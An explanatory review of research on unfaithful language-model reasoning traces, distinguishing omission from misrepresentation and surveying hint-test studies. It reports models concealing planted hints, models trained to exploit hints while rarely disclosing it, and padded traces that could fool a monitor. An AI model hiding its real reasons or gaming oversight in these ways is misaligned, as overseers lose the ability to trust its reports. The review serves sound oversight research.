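# Omission and Misrepresentation in Language Model Reasoning Traces

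## Reasoning traces and the two ways they can fail

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. People read it to learn how the model reached that answer, but it can fail to show this in two ways. It may leave out something that influenced the answer (omission), or it may present a step or reason as having produced the answer when it did not (misrepresentation). A single account can do both, even for a problem as simple as 36 + 59.

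Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for the network out of "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, and drew a graph of how the features affect one another. The graph showed two parallel routes. In one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, going from "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to "a sum ending in 5". Together, the two routes give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation omits the rough estimate, which the model used, and includes carrying,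 which it did not use as far as the graph shows.

Strictly, that reply is a self-report rather than a reasoning trace. The model had already answered 95, to a prompt that asked for one word, before it was asked how it got that answer. A model gives a self-report on request after it has answered, so the report cannot have helped to produce the answer, whereas a trace comes before the answer and may well have helped. The mismatch takes the same two forms in both kinds of text, though, and the problem here is simple enough to see them.

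The internal evidence is fairly good. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they repeated the analysis on the conversation itself. They also tested the last-digit feature in a different text, a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where it helps the model predict the publication year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the feature affects the model's output. However, their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing, so we can't entirely rule out a carrying mechanism that the tools missed.

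Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives a likely reason why a model's explanation of its arithmetic differs from the method it used. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that help, so it develops its own methods.

### Why people read a trace as an account

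Current reasoning models separate the trace from the answer with special delimiters. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats the trace as a sequence of sentences followed by a final answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, list planning, reflection, expressions of uncertainty and apparent moments of realisation among those sentences, alongside deductions. This mix makes a trace look a lot like a person working something out on paper.

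People have read reasoning traces as a view into the model's reasoning since the technique was introduced. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) got models to write intermediate steps by putting worked examples in the prompt, and described the result as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". The same sentence cautioned that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question, a caveat that later readers often dropped. An analogy with people also encourages this reading. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that thinking out loud often, though not always, gives some insight into a person's reasoning, and that it is natural to hope for the same from a model.

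The analogy is partly right, because a model computes each new word from the text so far, so what it has written can shape what it concludes. But that text also includes the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which information reaches the answer, one from the prompt through the trace and one directly from the prompt. Both are open at once, so a model can depend on its trace and still take something important from the prompt without writing it down. When Anthropic published its own tests of reasoning models in 2025, it wrote that there is no specific reason why a trace must reflect the true reasoning process.

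Readers are also poor at seeing how a model uses the text. Levy and colleagues took traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for school-level maths problems. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite a later one to see which deletions changed it. They then showed 80 people the later sentence with four earlier ones and asked them to pick the only one whose deletion had changed it. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a reader's sense of having followed the reasoning is weak evidence of how the model used it. The problems were easy, and the study tested links between sentences rather than the final answer, so it does not measure how often a trace misleads about the answer.

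### Faithful, plausible and correct

The standard terms, faithful and plausible, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that predates reasoning models. It calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The carrying explanation for 36 + 59 is highly plausible. A trace's faithfulness depends on how accurately it represents the model's computation, regardless of whether it convinces a reader.

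Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reasoned. They also imagine a system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model's answer, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad answers, even though no highlight would reflect what the model did.

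They conclude from this that human ratings of an explanation measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. In the user studies of *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces the least interpretable of four kinds of explanatory text, which included summaries of those traces. These low ratings do not establish whether the raw traces were faithful.

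A trace's faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If a model adding 36 and 59 misreads 59 as 56, writes down 36 + 56 and answers 92, its answer is wrong, but its trace is quite possibly faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly but gave an unfaithful account of how it reached the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that score explanations against human-provided answers, because a model can score well on them by matching what people think it should do.

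They admit that their definition leaves one large gap, because there is no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is. The usual workaround is a causal test, in which a factor belongs to the process if changing only that factor would change the answer.

### The two failures as sets

Once the process is a collection of causes, it is possible to compare it with the collection that a trace states. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, do nearly this. They define faithfulness through the difference between the concepts that a model's explanations imply were influential and the concepts that truly were. Let C be the set of factors that caused the answer, and S the set of factors that the trace states as causes. Then:

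- omission is C \ S, the causes that the trace does not state;
- misrepresentation is S \ C, the stated factors that were not causes;
- completeness is |C ∩ S| / |C|, the share of the causes that the trace states;
- accuracy is |C ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the stated factors that were causes.

Accuracy here describes the trace, regardless of whether the answer is right. Omission is similar to low recall in search and statistics, and misrepresentation is similar to low precision.

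In an invented case, a bank's model turns down a loan application with ten items in its file. Tests show that four of them caused the decision: income, existing debt, postcode and a note from a branch manager. Here are three traces the model might have written.

| Factors the trace states | Omitted | Misrepresented | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, years in current job | Postcode, manager's note | Years in current job | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 ≈ 67% |
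| Income | Debt, postcode, manager's note | None | 1/4 = 25% | 1/1 = 100% |
| All ten items in the file | None | Six items | 4/4 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% |

The second trace contains no false statement and hides most of the decision. The third hides nothing, and a reader who wants to know what sank the application is hardly better off than before. Either number alone is easy to push to 100%, by writing less or by writing more, so a score for "faithfulness" means little until one knows which of the two it tracks. (A trace that states no factors at all has completeness zero and no defined accuracy.)

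Jia and colleagues use "completeness" for a related quantity that doesn't require a list of factors. They call a trace complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for someone who has already read the trace.

Matton and colleagues give a real example. They asked GPT-3.5, by now an old model, which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described with a line about personality and skills. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Gender therefore influenced the answer and belongs in C. The explanations cited traits and skills in about 85% of cases and age in more than 60%, but never gender, so gender is an omission. The swap does not establish that age and traits are misrepresentations,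 because it changed only gender. Age may still have had a small effect on the answer, and testing for that would require varying age as well.

### What the sets leave out

Both sets depend on the vocabulary chosen, as the sum 36 + 59 shows. Suppose the causes are "last digits 6 and 9 give a 5" and "the total is near 92", and the stated steps are "add the ones", "carry the 1" and "add the tens". The ones-digit step arguably appears on both lists, which gives completeness of 1/2 and accuracy of 1/3. If both lists are instead described one level up, as "it added the two numbers", both scores are perfect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits faithfulness into four criteria, files this case under incompleteness alone and classes such accounts as "lossy, not false". That seems too lenient, because the model left out its shortcut and also stated a carry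 that is not among the causes.

Whether a claim to have carried a digit is false also depends on the model. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it added three ten-digit numbers. They found that states leading to the same output digit formed separate clusters for incoming carries of 0, 1 and 2. So this model does represent carries, and what holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku on two-digit sums does not hold for language models in general. But Qwen3-4B's method is very different from the one taught in school. It writes the leftmost digit first, before any of the digits that the carry comes from. Wen and colleagues think that it estimates a continuous quantity, say 1.51, and in effect rounds it down to a carry of 1. If Qwen3-4B wrote "carry the 1", an evaluator who asks only whether the computation involved a carry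 would call that accurate, but one who asks whether the model worked through the columns from right to left would not.

The definitions also treat causation as all or nothing. A factor might raise the probability of the chosen answer from 55% to 90% without changing which answer is most likely, and a test that checks only for changed answers would not count it as a cause. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, criticised earlier tests for this and proposed measuring the total shift in the model's probabilities over the possible answers. Matton and colleagues use no cut-off. They give each concept one score for how far changing it moves the distribution of answers and another for how often the explanations cite it as a cause, and they measure faithfulness as the correlation between the two. This fits better with Jacovi and Goldberg, who called strict faithfulness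 a "unicorn" and argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree. However, an evaluator cannot tell from a low correlation alone which failure occurred, and still has to choose a cut-off and sort the factors by it to find out.

A trace can also name the right factors but misdescribe the part each one played. In the loan case, a trace could list exactly the four causes, scoring 100% on both measures, and still present the manager's note as a point in the applicant's favour when it had counted against them. Or it could call income decisive and the postcode a tiebreaker when the reverse was true. Barez and colleagues define a faithful account as one that identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. The weight of each factor, at least, can be measured. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models on example decisions that followed randomly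 generated weights for each attribute, measured how far the models had adopted those weights, and then asked the models to report them. The models did so effectively, and further training improved their reports. These were self-reports about a kind of decision, not traces of a single one, but they show that a model's account of how much a factor counted can be checked.

### Why only important factors count

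No trace could state every cause. Anthropic says that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, note that this work is spread across the whole network at once, and that putting it into a sequence of sentences necessarily compresses it and loses detail. Much of that detail is not worth reporting. In the addition prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that seemed to register only that the text was about numbers, or that made a number more likely as the next word. The model needs these features, but a trace that reported them would be longer and no more useful. So C has to mean the important causes, and an omission is a failure only when the trace leaves out one of those.

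The disagreement is then over what is important. Zaman and Srivastava propose a practical standard: a trace has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. They add that a trace can meet this standard while omitting a cue that researchers planted in the prompt, even one that changed the answer. They would call such a trace incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. This is surely right for the many small influences on any answer, but it is harder to accept for a factor that decided the outcome. People usually read a trace to learn what the model would do with the next case, since they can already see its answer to this one. Someone who had read GPT-3.5's reasons for preferring the second nursing candidate, such as her problem-solving skills, would have expected the same choice after the candidates' genders were swapped, and would have been wrong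 most of the time.

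## Deciding which failure a trace shows

Nobody can call a reason missing or false before finding out what moved the answer, so an evaluator who wants to sort a trace should take the questions in this order:

1. Which factors changed the answer?
2. Which factors does the trace cite as reasons, and not merely repeat from the prompt?
3. Which of the stated steps made a difference to the answer?
4. Does the trace state or imply that its reasons are the whole story?

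A trace shows omission if it does not cite a factor that changed the answer. It shows misrepresentation if it cites a factor that did not change the answer, or if it presents a step as part of the argument when that step made no difference. A trace that omits a factor and also presents its list of reasons as complete shows both failures.

### Working through the questions

To find out which factors changed the answer, the evaluator has to alter the prompt one factor at a time and rerun the model, more than once if its answers vary, because reading the trace can't show this. Researchers often use a hint test, in which they add a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's suggested answer, keep the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether the trace mentions the cue. This identifies one factor in C, the set of causes, and leaves the rest unknown. A hint test can therefore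 detect an omission, but it can't show that the reasons the trace gives are false.

It is hard to judge whether a trace cites a factor as a reason. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran several automatic classifiers over 10,276 traces from 12 open models, all from cases in which a hint had changed the answer. One classifier searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed whatever it did not catch to a panel of three language models. Another was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. On sycophancy hints, where someone's opinion favours an answer, the phrase search and panel accepted 97.3% of the traces and Sonnet accepted 53.9%. Sonnet rejected 883 of the 885 traces on which the two disagreed. The choice of classifier also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh in the ranking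 of the 12 models.

A typical disputed trace mentions that the professor suggested B, presents a careful analysis of the chemistry, and ends "I also arrive at B". Young considers both verdicts defensible because one classifier checks for a mention of the hint and the other for dependence on it. Dependence is the better standard for sorting failures, though. In every case collected, the model had given a different answer without the hint, so it very probably did not reach B independently. Chance could explain a few of the switches, but Young ran the models on a setting that removes most of the randomness. A trace like this mentions the hint, omits it as a reason for the answer, and claims that the model reached B independently.

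A strict classifier can also accept too many traces. For the hints that Young placed in the question's metadata, Sonnet accepted 297 traces that the other method rejected. In Young's example, the trace describes an answer as "most consistent with the expected format". Sonnet took this as a reference to the hint, but few readers would learn from it that the prompt contained the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that a model may mention a cue only when comparing it with its finished answer, without the cue having affected the reasoning.

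To find out which steps affected the answer, the evaluator edits the trace. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) did this with traces in which a model works out a molecule from a written description. The researchers replaced a correct mention of a functional group, a cluster of atoms that gives a molecule its typical reactions, with a random wrong one. The log-probability of the answer fell by less than 0.01 on average, both for groups the model had copied from the description and for groups it had worked out itself. These mentions had almost no effect on the answer, even though a chemist would read them as the core of the argument.

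Other idle steps come after the model has settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used internal signals to estimate when each of nine models committed to its answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% came after the model had committed, while the trace continued with text that looked like deliberation. The commitment point is an estimate, although they checked it against several other methods. Late text misrepresents the reasoning when it treats a choice the model has already made as still open, but a late step presented as a check may be accurate, since someone can check a sum they already trust.

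### One decision, five traces

An invented case shows how the questions work together. A council asks a model which of two firms should repair a school roof. Both quote the same price. Firm A has better reviews, while firm B offers a longer guarantee and has an office nearer the school. The file also includes a statement that the head teacher wants firm B to get the job. The model picks firm B.

An evaluator now tests the file. The model picks firm A when she either deletes the head teacher's line or makes the two guarantees equal. It still picks firm B when she moves firm B's office to the next county or gives the firms equal reviews. So the guarantee and the head teacher's wish caused the choice. Suppose these results hold for each of the five traces below, all of which end with "Firm B".

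| Version | Trace | Completeness | Accuracy | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | "Firm B has the longer guarantee, and the head teacher wants firm B. Both count in its favour." | 2/2 | 2/2 | None |
| Silence about a cue | "Firm B has the longer guarantee, which counts in its favour." | 1/2 | 1/1 | Omission |
| Idle step | "Firm B has the longer guarantee, which should save £2,000 in repairs, and the head teacher wants firm B. Both count in its favour." | 2/2 | 2/3 | Misrepresentation |
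| False attribution | "Firm B's office is nearer, so it could fix leaks sooner. That settles it." | 0/2 | 0/1 | Both |
| Denial | "Firm B has the longer guarantee, which counts in its favour. The head teacher's wishes played no part." | 1/2 | 1/1 | Both |

In the idle-step version, the evaluator changes £2,000 to £20 and the model still picks firm B. This is a mild misrepresentation, because the trace only adds the saving to a reason that did count, and a reader who believed every word would still predict the model's choices fairly well. The false attribution is much worse. Firm B's office really is nearer, but the trace falsely claims that this settled the matter, and an evaluator who only checks the facts in a trace will miss this error.

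The two measures cannot distinguish denial from silence, because both get identical scores. Accuracy counts only the factors that a trace presents as causes, and the denial presents only the guarantee, which was a cause. But the denial also falsely states that the head teacher's choice did not affect the answer, and so presents the guarantee as having produced the answer without it. Misrepresentation therefore has to include false statements that a factor did not matter as well as false statements that one did. The procedure needs its fourth question because the two sets alone cannot show whether a trace contains a false denial.

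### When silence becomes a false statement

The line between omitting an influence and denying it is not sharp. Matton and colleagues hold that when GPT-3.5 explained its choice of nurse by the candidates' traits, its explanations "imply by omission" that gender had no influence. This view has some merit, because people tend to assume an explanation is complete. But if omitting an influence always implied denying it, every omission would be a misrepresentation, and there would be only one failure to look for.

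A simple check helps: add the missing cause to the trace and see whether the text now contradicts itself. (Philosophers of language use much the same check to separate what a sentence implies from what it states.)

- "Firm B has the longer guarantee, which counts in its favour" passes easily. The head teacher's wish can go in the next sentence, and nothing clashes.
- "I chose firm B because of its guarantee" also passes, though less comfortably. One can go on "and because the head teacher wanted it", but a reader who never saw the addition would probably have assumed that the guarantee was enough.
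- "I compared the firms on their merits alone, and firm B's guarantee is longer" fails. So does "that settles it".
- The disputed "I also arrive at B" in Young's example fails too, since a model that followed the professor did not get there separately.

A plain "because" is hard to classify because its meaning depends on what the reader asked for. If the council's form requires "all reasons for the decision", then "because of its guarantee" implies that the guarantee was the only reason, which is false. If the model writes the same words while reasoning through the file, they imply much less. An evaluator who can't tell which case applies should record an omission and note the implication beside it. Counting it as a misrepresentation would penalize the trace for something a reader inferred.

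### The four criteria of Barez and colleagues

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness differently, into four criteria that a trace has to meet:

- **Causal relevance.** Each stated step matters to the answer. If one can replace a step with its logical opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning. A chain of correct steps fails here if something else produced the answer, as happens with ulterior motives.
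- **Completeness.** The trace discloses every critical cause.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or the law.

Their example of failed dependence uses a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. Someone adds a false line to the prompt that gives the sum of the sides as 32. A model might work through Pythagoras' theorem correctly, then copy 32 from the prompt in its last step without saying where the number came from.

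Soundness means only that the reasoning is good, though alongside completeness it is easily misread as requiring everything in the trace to be true of the model. If a model misreads 59 as 56 in a sum, its solution is unsound, but its trace may still be faithful. Barez and colleagues recognise this and write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. A few lines later they contradict this by calling the four criteria "jointly necessary". The first view is better. The criterion in their list closest to the accuracy of a trace is causal relevance, while causal dependence covers cases where the whole argument made no difference to the answer.

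They then match three known failure modes to the criteria that each violates.

| Failure mode | What happens | Criteria violated |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | Something in the prompt steers the answer, and the trace argues for that answer on other grounds | Causal dependence, causal relevance, completeness |
| Silent error correction | The trace contains a mistake, and later text or the answer is right, with no acknowledgement | Causal relevance, completeness, soundness |
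| Latent shortcuts | The model reaches the answer by a route, such as a memorised pattern, that the trace does not mention | Completeness |

Every row of the table lists a violation of completeness, so on this account omission is always present and the modes differ in what accompanies it. The table is therefore a good guide to mixed failures, but it has no place for a trace that discloses all the causes and then adds padding. The idle-step version of the roof case, for example, violates only causal relevance, which matches none of the three modes. Denial also fits the table badly. Deleting the sentence "The head teacher's wishes played no part" would leave the answer unchanged, so it counts as one more irrelevant step under the test for causal relevance, even though it is the most misleading sentence in the five traces.

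A hint test also cannot establish on its own that a trace belongs in the first row, bias-driven rationalisation. In the silence version, the trace left out a cue that steered the model, but the guarantee it stated was also a real cause of the answer. The trace therefore fails only on completeness. To put a trace in the first row, an evaluator has to test the reasons it gives as well as the cue it leaves out.

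### Two schemes that cut across the line

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models and give a cause for each unfaithful one. The causes fall under two headings. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model constructs its steps afterwards to justify an answer already fixed. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. Both definitions sound like misrepresentation. The finer signals under them tell a different story, because the commonest signal under each heading is a kind of leaving out:

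- Under post-hoc reasoning, 42.0% of cases show "selective explanation bias", where the trace dwells on whatever supports the answer and neglects the alternatives.
- Under spurious chains, 47.7% show "step skipping", where the trace jumps to a conclusion without the steps in between.

The post-hoc and spurious categories also both include signs closer to misrepresentation. Post-hoc reasoning can distort earlier conclusions to fit the answer, and spurious chains can include justifications that have little to do with the answer. So readers can't tell from the label "post-hoc" or "spurious" whether a trace leaves something out or contains something false.

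A deeper weakness of the labels is that the experts read the traces and did not test the models. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat visible signs as a practical substitute for the model's reasoning, which they could not observe. But a step missing from the trace may also be missing from the computation, in which case the trace has omitted nothing. One trace that they print as unfaithful answers a question about what "coma" originally stood for. The model notes that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and concludes, correctly, that it did not stand for anything. The experts object that the model overturned its previous reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to find any reversal in the trace. The two experts agreed closely by the end of their three rounds, but this shows only that they read the traces consistently. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that human judgement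 of an explanation tends to measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies an output as deceptive if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model has any aim in doing so. It distinguishes three mechanisms. Fabrication is producing false content, which in reasoning includes after-the-fact rationalisations. Omission is failing to provide relevant true information, which in reasoning includes skipping steps and ignoring alternatives. Pragmatic distortion is making technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication, which in reasoning includes giving valid-looking arguments with hidden gaps.

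This scheme is the most useful of the three for the plain "because", which fits the category of pragmatic distortion exactly: it is true but incomplete, and likely to leave a false impression. The fabrication category is less helpful because it does not distinguish falsehoods about the world from falsehoods about the model. Suppose the model wrongly recalls that firm B's guarantee lasts 50 years and picks firm B for that reason. The 50-year figure is a fabrication, but a trace that cites it gives an accurate account of the choice. A trace that cites the nearby office states a true fact but gives a false account of the choice.

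The scheme is also hard to apply consistently. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested fabrication but only 18% tested omission. Their main text cites FaithCoT-Bench as work that addresses omission, but their appendix codes it as fabrication alone. The appendix gives the same code to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. Barez and colleagues cite that study for traces that never mentioned how reordering the answer options had influenced the model. Leaving out that influence is an omission, and the arguments the models gave instead may well be fabrications. A single code per study records only one of these failures, so the 18% is probably too low.

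### Whether one failure occurs without the other

One objection is that sorting the failures may be wasted effort if they usually occur together, as they do in two of the three modes that Barez and colleagues describe. An audit of individual steps, which belongs with the tests for idle steps, supports this objection, since most of the steps it flagged fitted several types.

The objection is correct for the worst traces. Completeness and accuracy have the same numerator, the number of stated factors that were causes, so both are zero if a trace states some reasons and none of them was a cause. A trace that gets every reason wrong must therefore also have left out every real one. The chemistry traces are probably close to this case, because if the stated functional groups hardly affect the answer, the answer must depend mostly on something the trace does not identify.

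Outside that case, either score can be perfect while the other is poor. Zaman and Srivastava tested omission by giving three small models questions with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and selecting the traces that did not mention the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, left the trace written with the hint in place, and measured the probability of the hinted answer. Compared with the model's ordinary trace, this trace shifted that probability in every combination of model and dataset. The stated steps therefore influenced the answer, but the trace omitted the hint that had led to them. However, the model they used to detect mentions of the hint missed most of them, so some of these traces may have named the professor. They repeated two of their other tests on traces with no hint words, and those findings held.

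Misrepresentation without omission is less studied, but it is easy to produce. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a model trained on solutions to school-level maths problems that included unnecessary steps. At one level of difficulty, the model's traces contained an average of 2.5 unnecessary quantities, and only 40% of traces had none, compared with 99.9% after standard training. Such a trace can contain the entire derivation and still mislead a reader about which quantities mattered. However, a step that the problem does not need could still help the model, and only editing the trace would show whether it did. *Asymmetric Risks of Unfaithful Reasoning*, a LessWrong post, gives a hypothetical example of how such padding could affect oversight. Model A states the true cause of its behaviour cleanly, while model B states the same cause amid a lot of plausible clutter. A monitor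 comparing the two may rate B as less harmful, even though B has hidden nothing.

The balance between omission and misrepresentation also seems to vary with the task. Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. On questions about social bias, the models' explanations hid influences on the answers, including the influence of the models' own safety measures. On medical questions, the researchers report that the explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

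Even when a trace has both failures, finding one does not reveal the other. An evaluator who discovers that the distance to firm B's office made no difference still doesn't know that the head teacher's wish did. The two failures also need different repairs. Deleting the clause about £2,000 completely repairs the idle-step trace. The silent trace is missing a cause, which no deletion can supply, so the evaluator has to go back to the prompt to find it.

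## Testing for influences the trace leaves out

Reading a trace cannot reveal a cause that the trace omits, so researchers usually plant a cause themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long out of date. Cornish and Rogers (2025) describe two of the experiments in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). In the other, they added a suggested answer. According to Chua and Evans (2025) in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, the models justified their answers after the fact and did not mention the cues.

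### The hint test step by step

Later hint tests have mostly kept this design:

1. Ask the model a set of questions without any cue and record its answers.
2. Ask each question again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the answer the cue points to.
4. Read each of those traces, or have another model read them, and count the ones that cite the cue as a reason.
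5. Estimate how many of the switches would have happened anyway, and correct for them.

Keeping only the traces where the model switched its answer ties the cue to the answer, but it also discards a lot of evidence. A cue that agrees with the answer the model would have given without it can't cause a switch, so the test excludes that trace even if the cue made the model check its work less.

Chua and Evans gave their judge model a strict standard. To count as acknowledging the cue, a trace has to indicate that the model would have chosen differently without it, and repeating the cue is not enough. Evaluators also need to compare the judge with human readers, and overall accuracy is a poor way to do that. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 traces, but a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on about 84. The precision (36%) and recall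 (31%) of their judge imply that about 16 of the traces acknowledged the hint and that the judge found 5 of them.

The correction for chance matters because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Chua and Evans put this at 1–5% of cases, while their cues typically made reasoning models switch in 10–30%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that reuse the same layers several times, corrects for it with a simple ratio:

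score = min(q / R, 1)

Here q is the share of hinted answers that a monitor attributes to the cue after reading the trace, and R is the share of those answers that the cue caused.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and changes 3% of its answers when asked again without a cue. If those changes are spread evenly over the other three options, about 10 will land on the option a cue would have pointed to. If a strong cue produces 200 switches and 80 of the traces cite it, the raw rate is 40%, R is 190/200, and the corrected rate is 42%. If a weak cue produces 20 switches and 8 of the traces cite it, the raw rate is the same, but R is only 10/20, so the corrected rate is 80%. The correction assumes that no trace cites the cue when the switch happened by chance, which is reasonable but not certain.

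*CRoS* (2026) instead reduces the problem through its choice of questions. It uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer, and gives wrong hints on questions the model first answered correctly. Correct hints are more troublesome because they can only cause a switch on questions the model first got wrong, and the model may get those right on a second attempt without using the hint. The test then wrongly counts an omission.

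### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering, do better on this test than the models Turpin and colleagues studied. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59% of switched cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training, did so in 7%. The advantage varied a lot with the cue. When a black square marked the suggested option, R1's rate was 25%. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the traces from every model almost always left out that this had prompted the change.

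Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported lower figures. Averaged over all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included a message about unauthorised access to the system, Claude's rate rose to 41% and R1's fell to 19%, so the models did not consistently hide whatever would look bad. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions either.

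Chen and colleagues also trained models in environments that rewarded wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that wrongly marks fish as the answer. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint. Its trace very likely both omits the hint's influence and misrepresents why the model chose fish. The 2% figure shows what training can produce, but it is not an estimate for models in ordinary use, because these models were rewarded for following hints.

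Anthropic notes that its tests used contrived hints and multiple-choice questions, and that the tasks may have been easy enough for the models to solve without writing out their reasoning. It suggests that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid writing down what it relies on. That is possible, but in these tests the models mentioned the hints less often on the harder questions.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger version with 12 open models, 498 exam and graduate-level science questions, and six kinds of hint. The 41,832 runs produced the 10,276 traces that Young later used to compare classifiers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each word explained little of the variation between models (R² = 0.07).

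Cornish and Rogers tested only R1, on 445 logic puzzles. One of their hints was a developer's note stating that the correct answer was (A). In 31 puzzles the note led R1 to abandon the right answer for (A), and in 30 of those the trace acknowledged the note. Four groups have now measured R1, with very different results.

| Study | Hint and judge | R1's mention rate after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Black square beside an option | 25% |
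| Anthropic | Average over all hint types | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young | Five text hints, Sonnet as judge | 74.8% |
| Young | The same traces, phrase search and panel of models | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Developer's note with a wrong answer | 97% (30 of 31) |

Young offers three reasons for the gap with the 39% figure: more explicit hints, a possible update to the version of R1 that the provider served, and a judge that counted more statements as acknowledgement. The two rows for Young use identical traces, so the 20-point difference between them is due to the judge alone. The 39% figure describes R1 with one set of hints, one set of questions and one judge, so comparing it with another study's figure for a different model would be a mistake.

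Readers who see only the final answer learn much less about the influence of hints than those who see the trace. Young searched traces and answers for keywords from the hints and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93.0% of traces and no answers. A short final answer naturally leaves out most of what the trace contains, so the evidence doesn't justify Young's description of this gap as suppression. Still, a company that hides the traces from its users also hides most of the disclosures.

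### What selective mention shows

Models mention some kinds of hint much more often than others. These are Young's results for all 12 models combined, leaving out a sixth hint that only reordered the options.

| Hint | What it tells the model | Switches | Mentioned, by Sonnet | Mentioned, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
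| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

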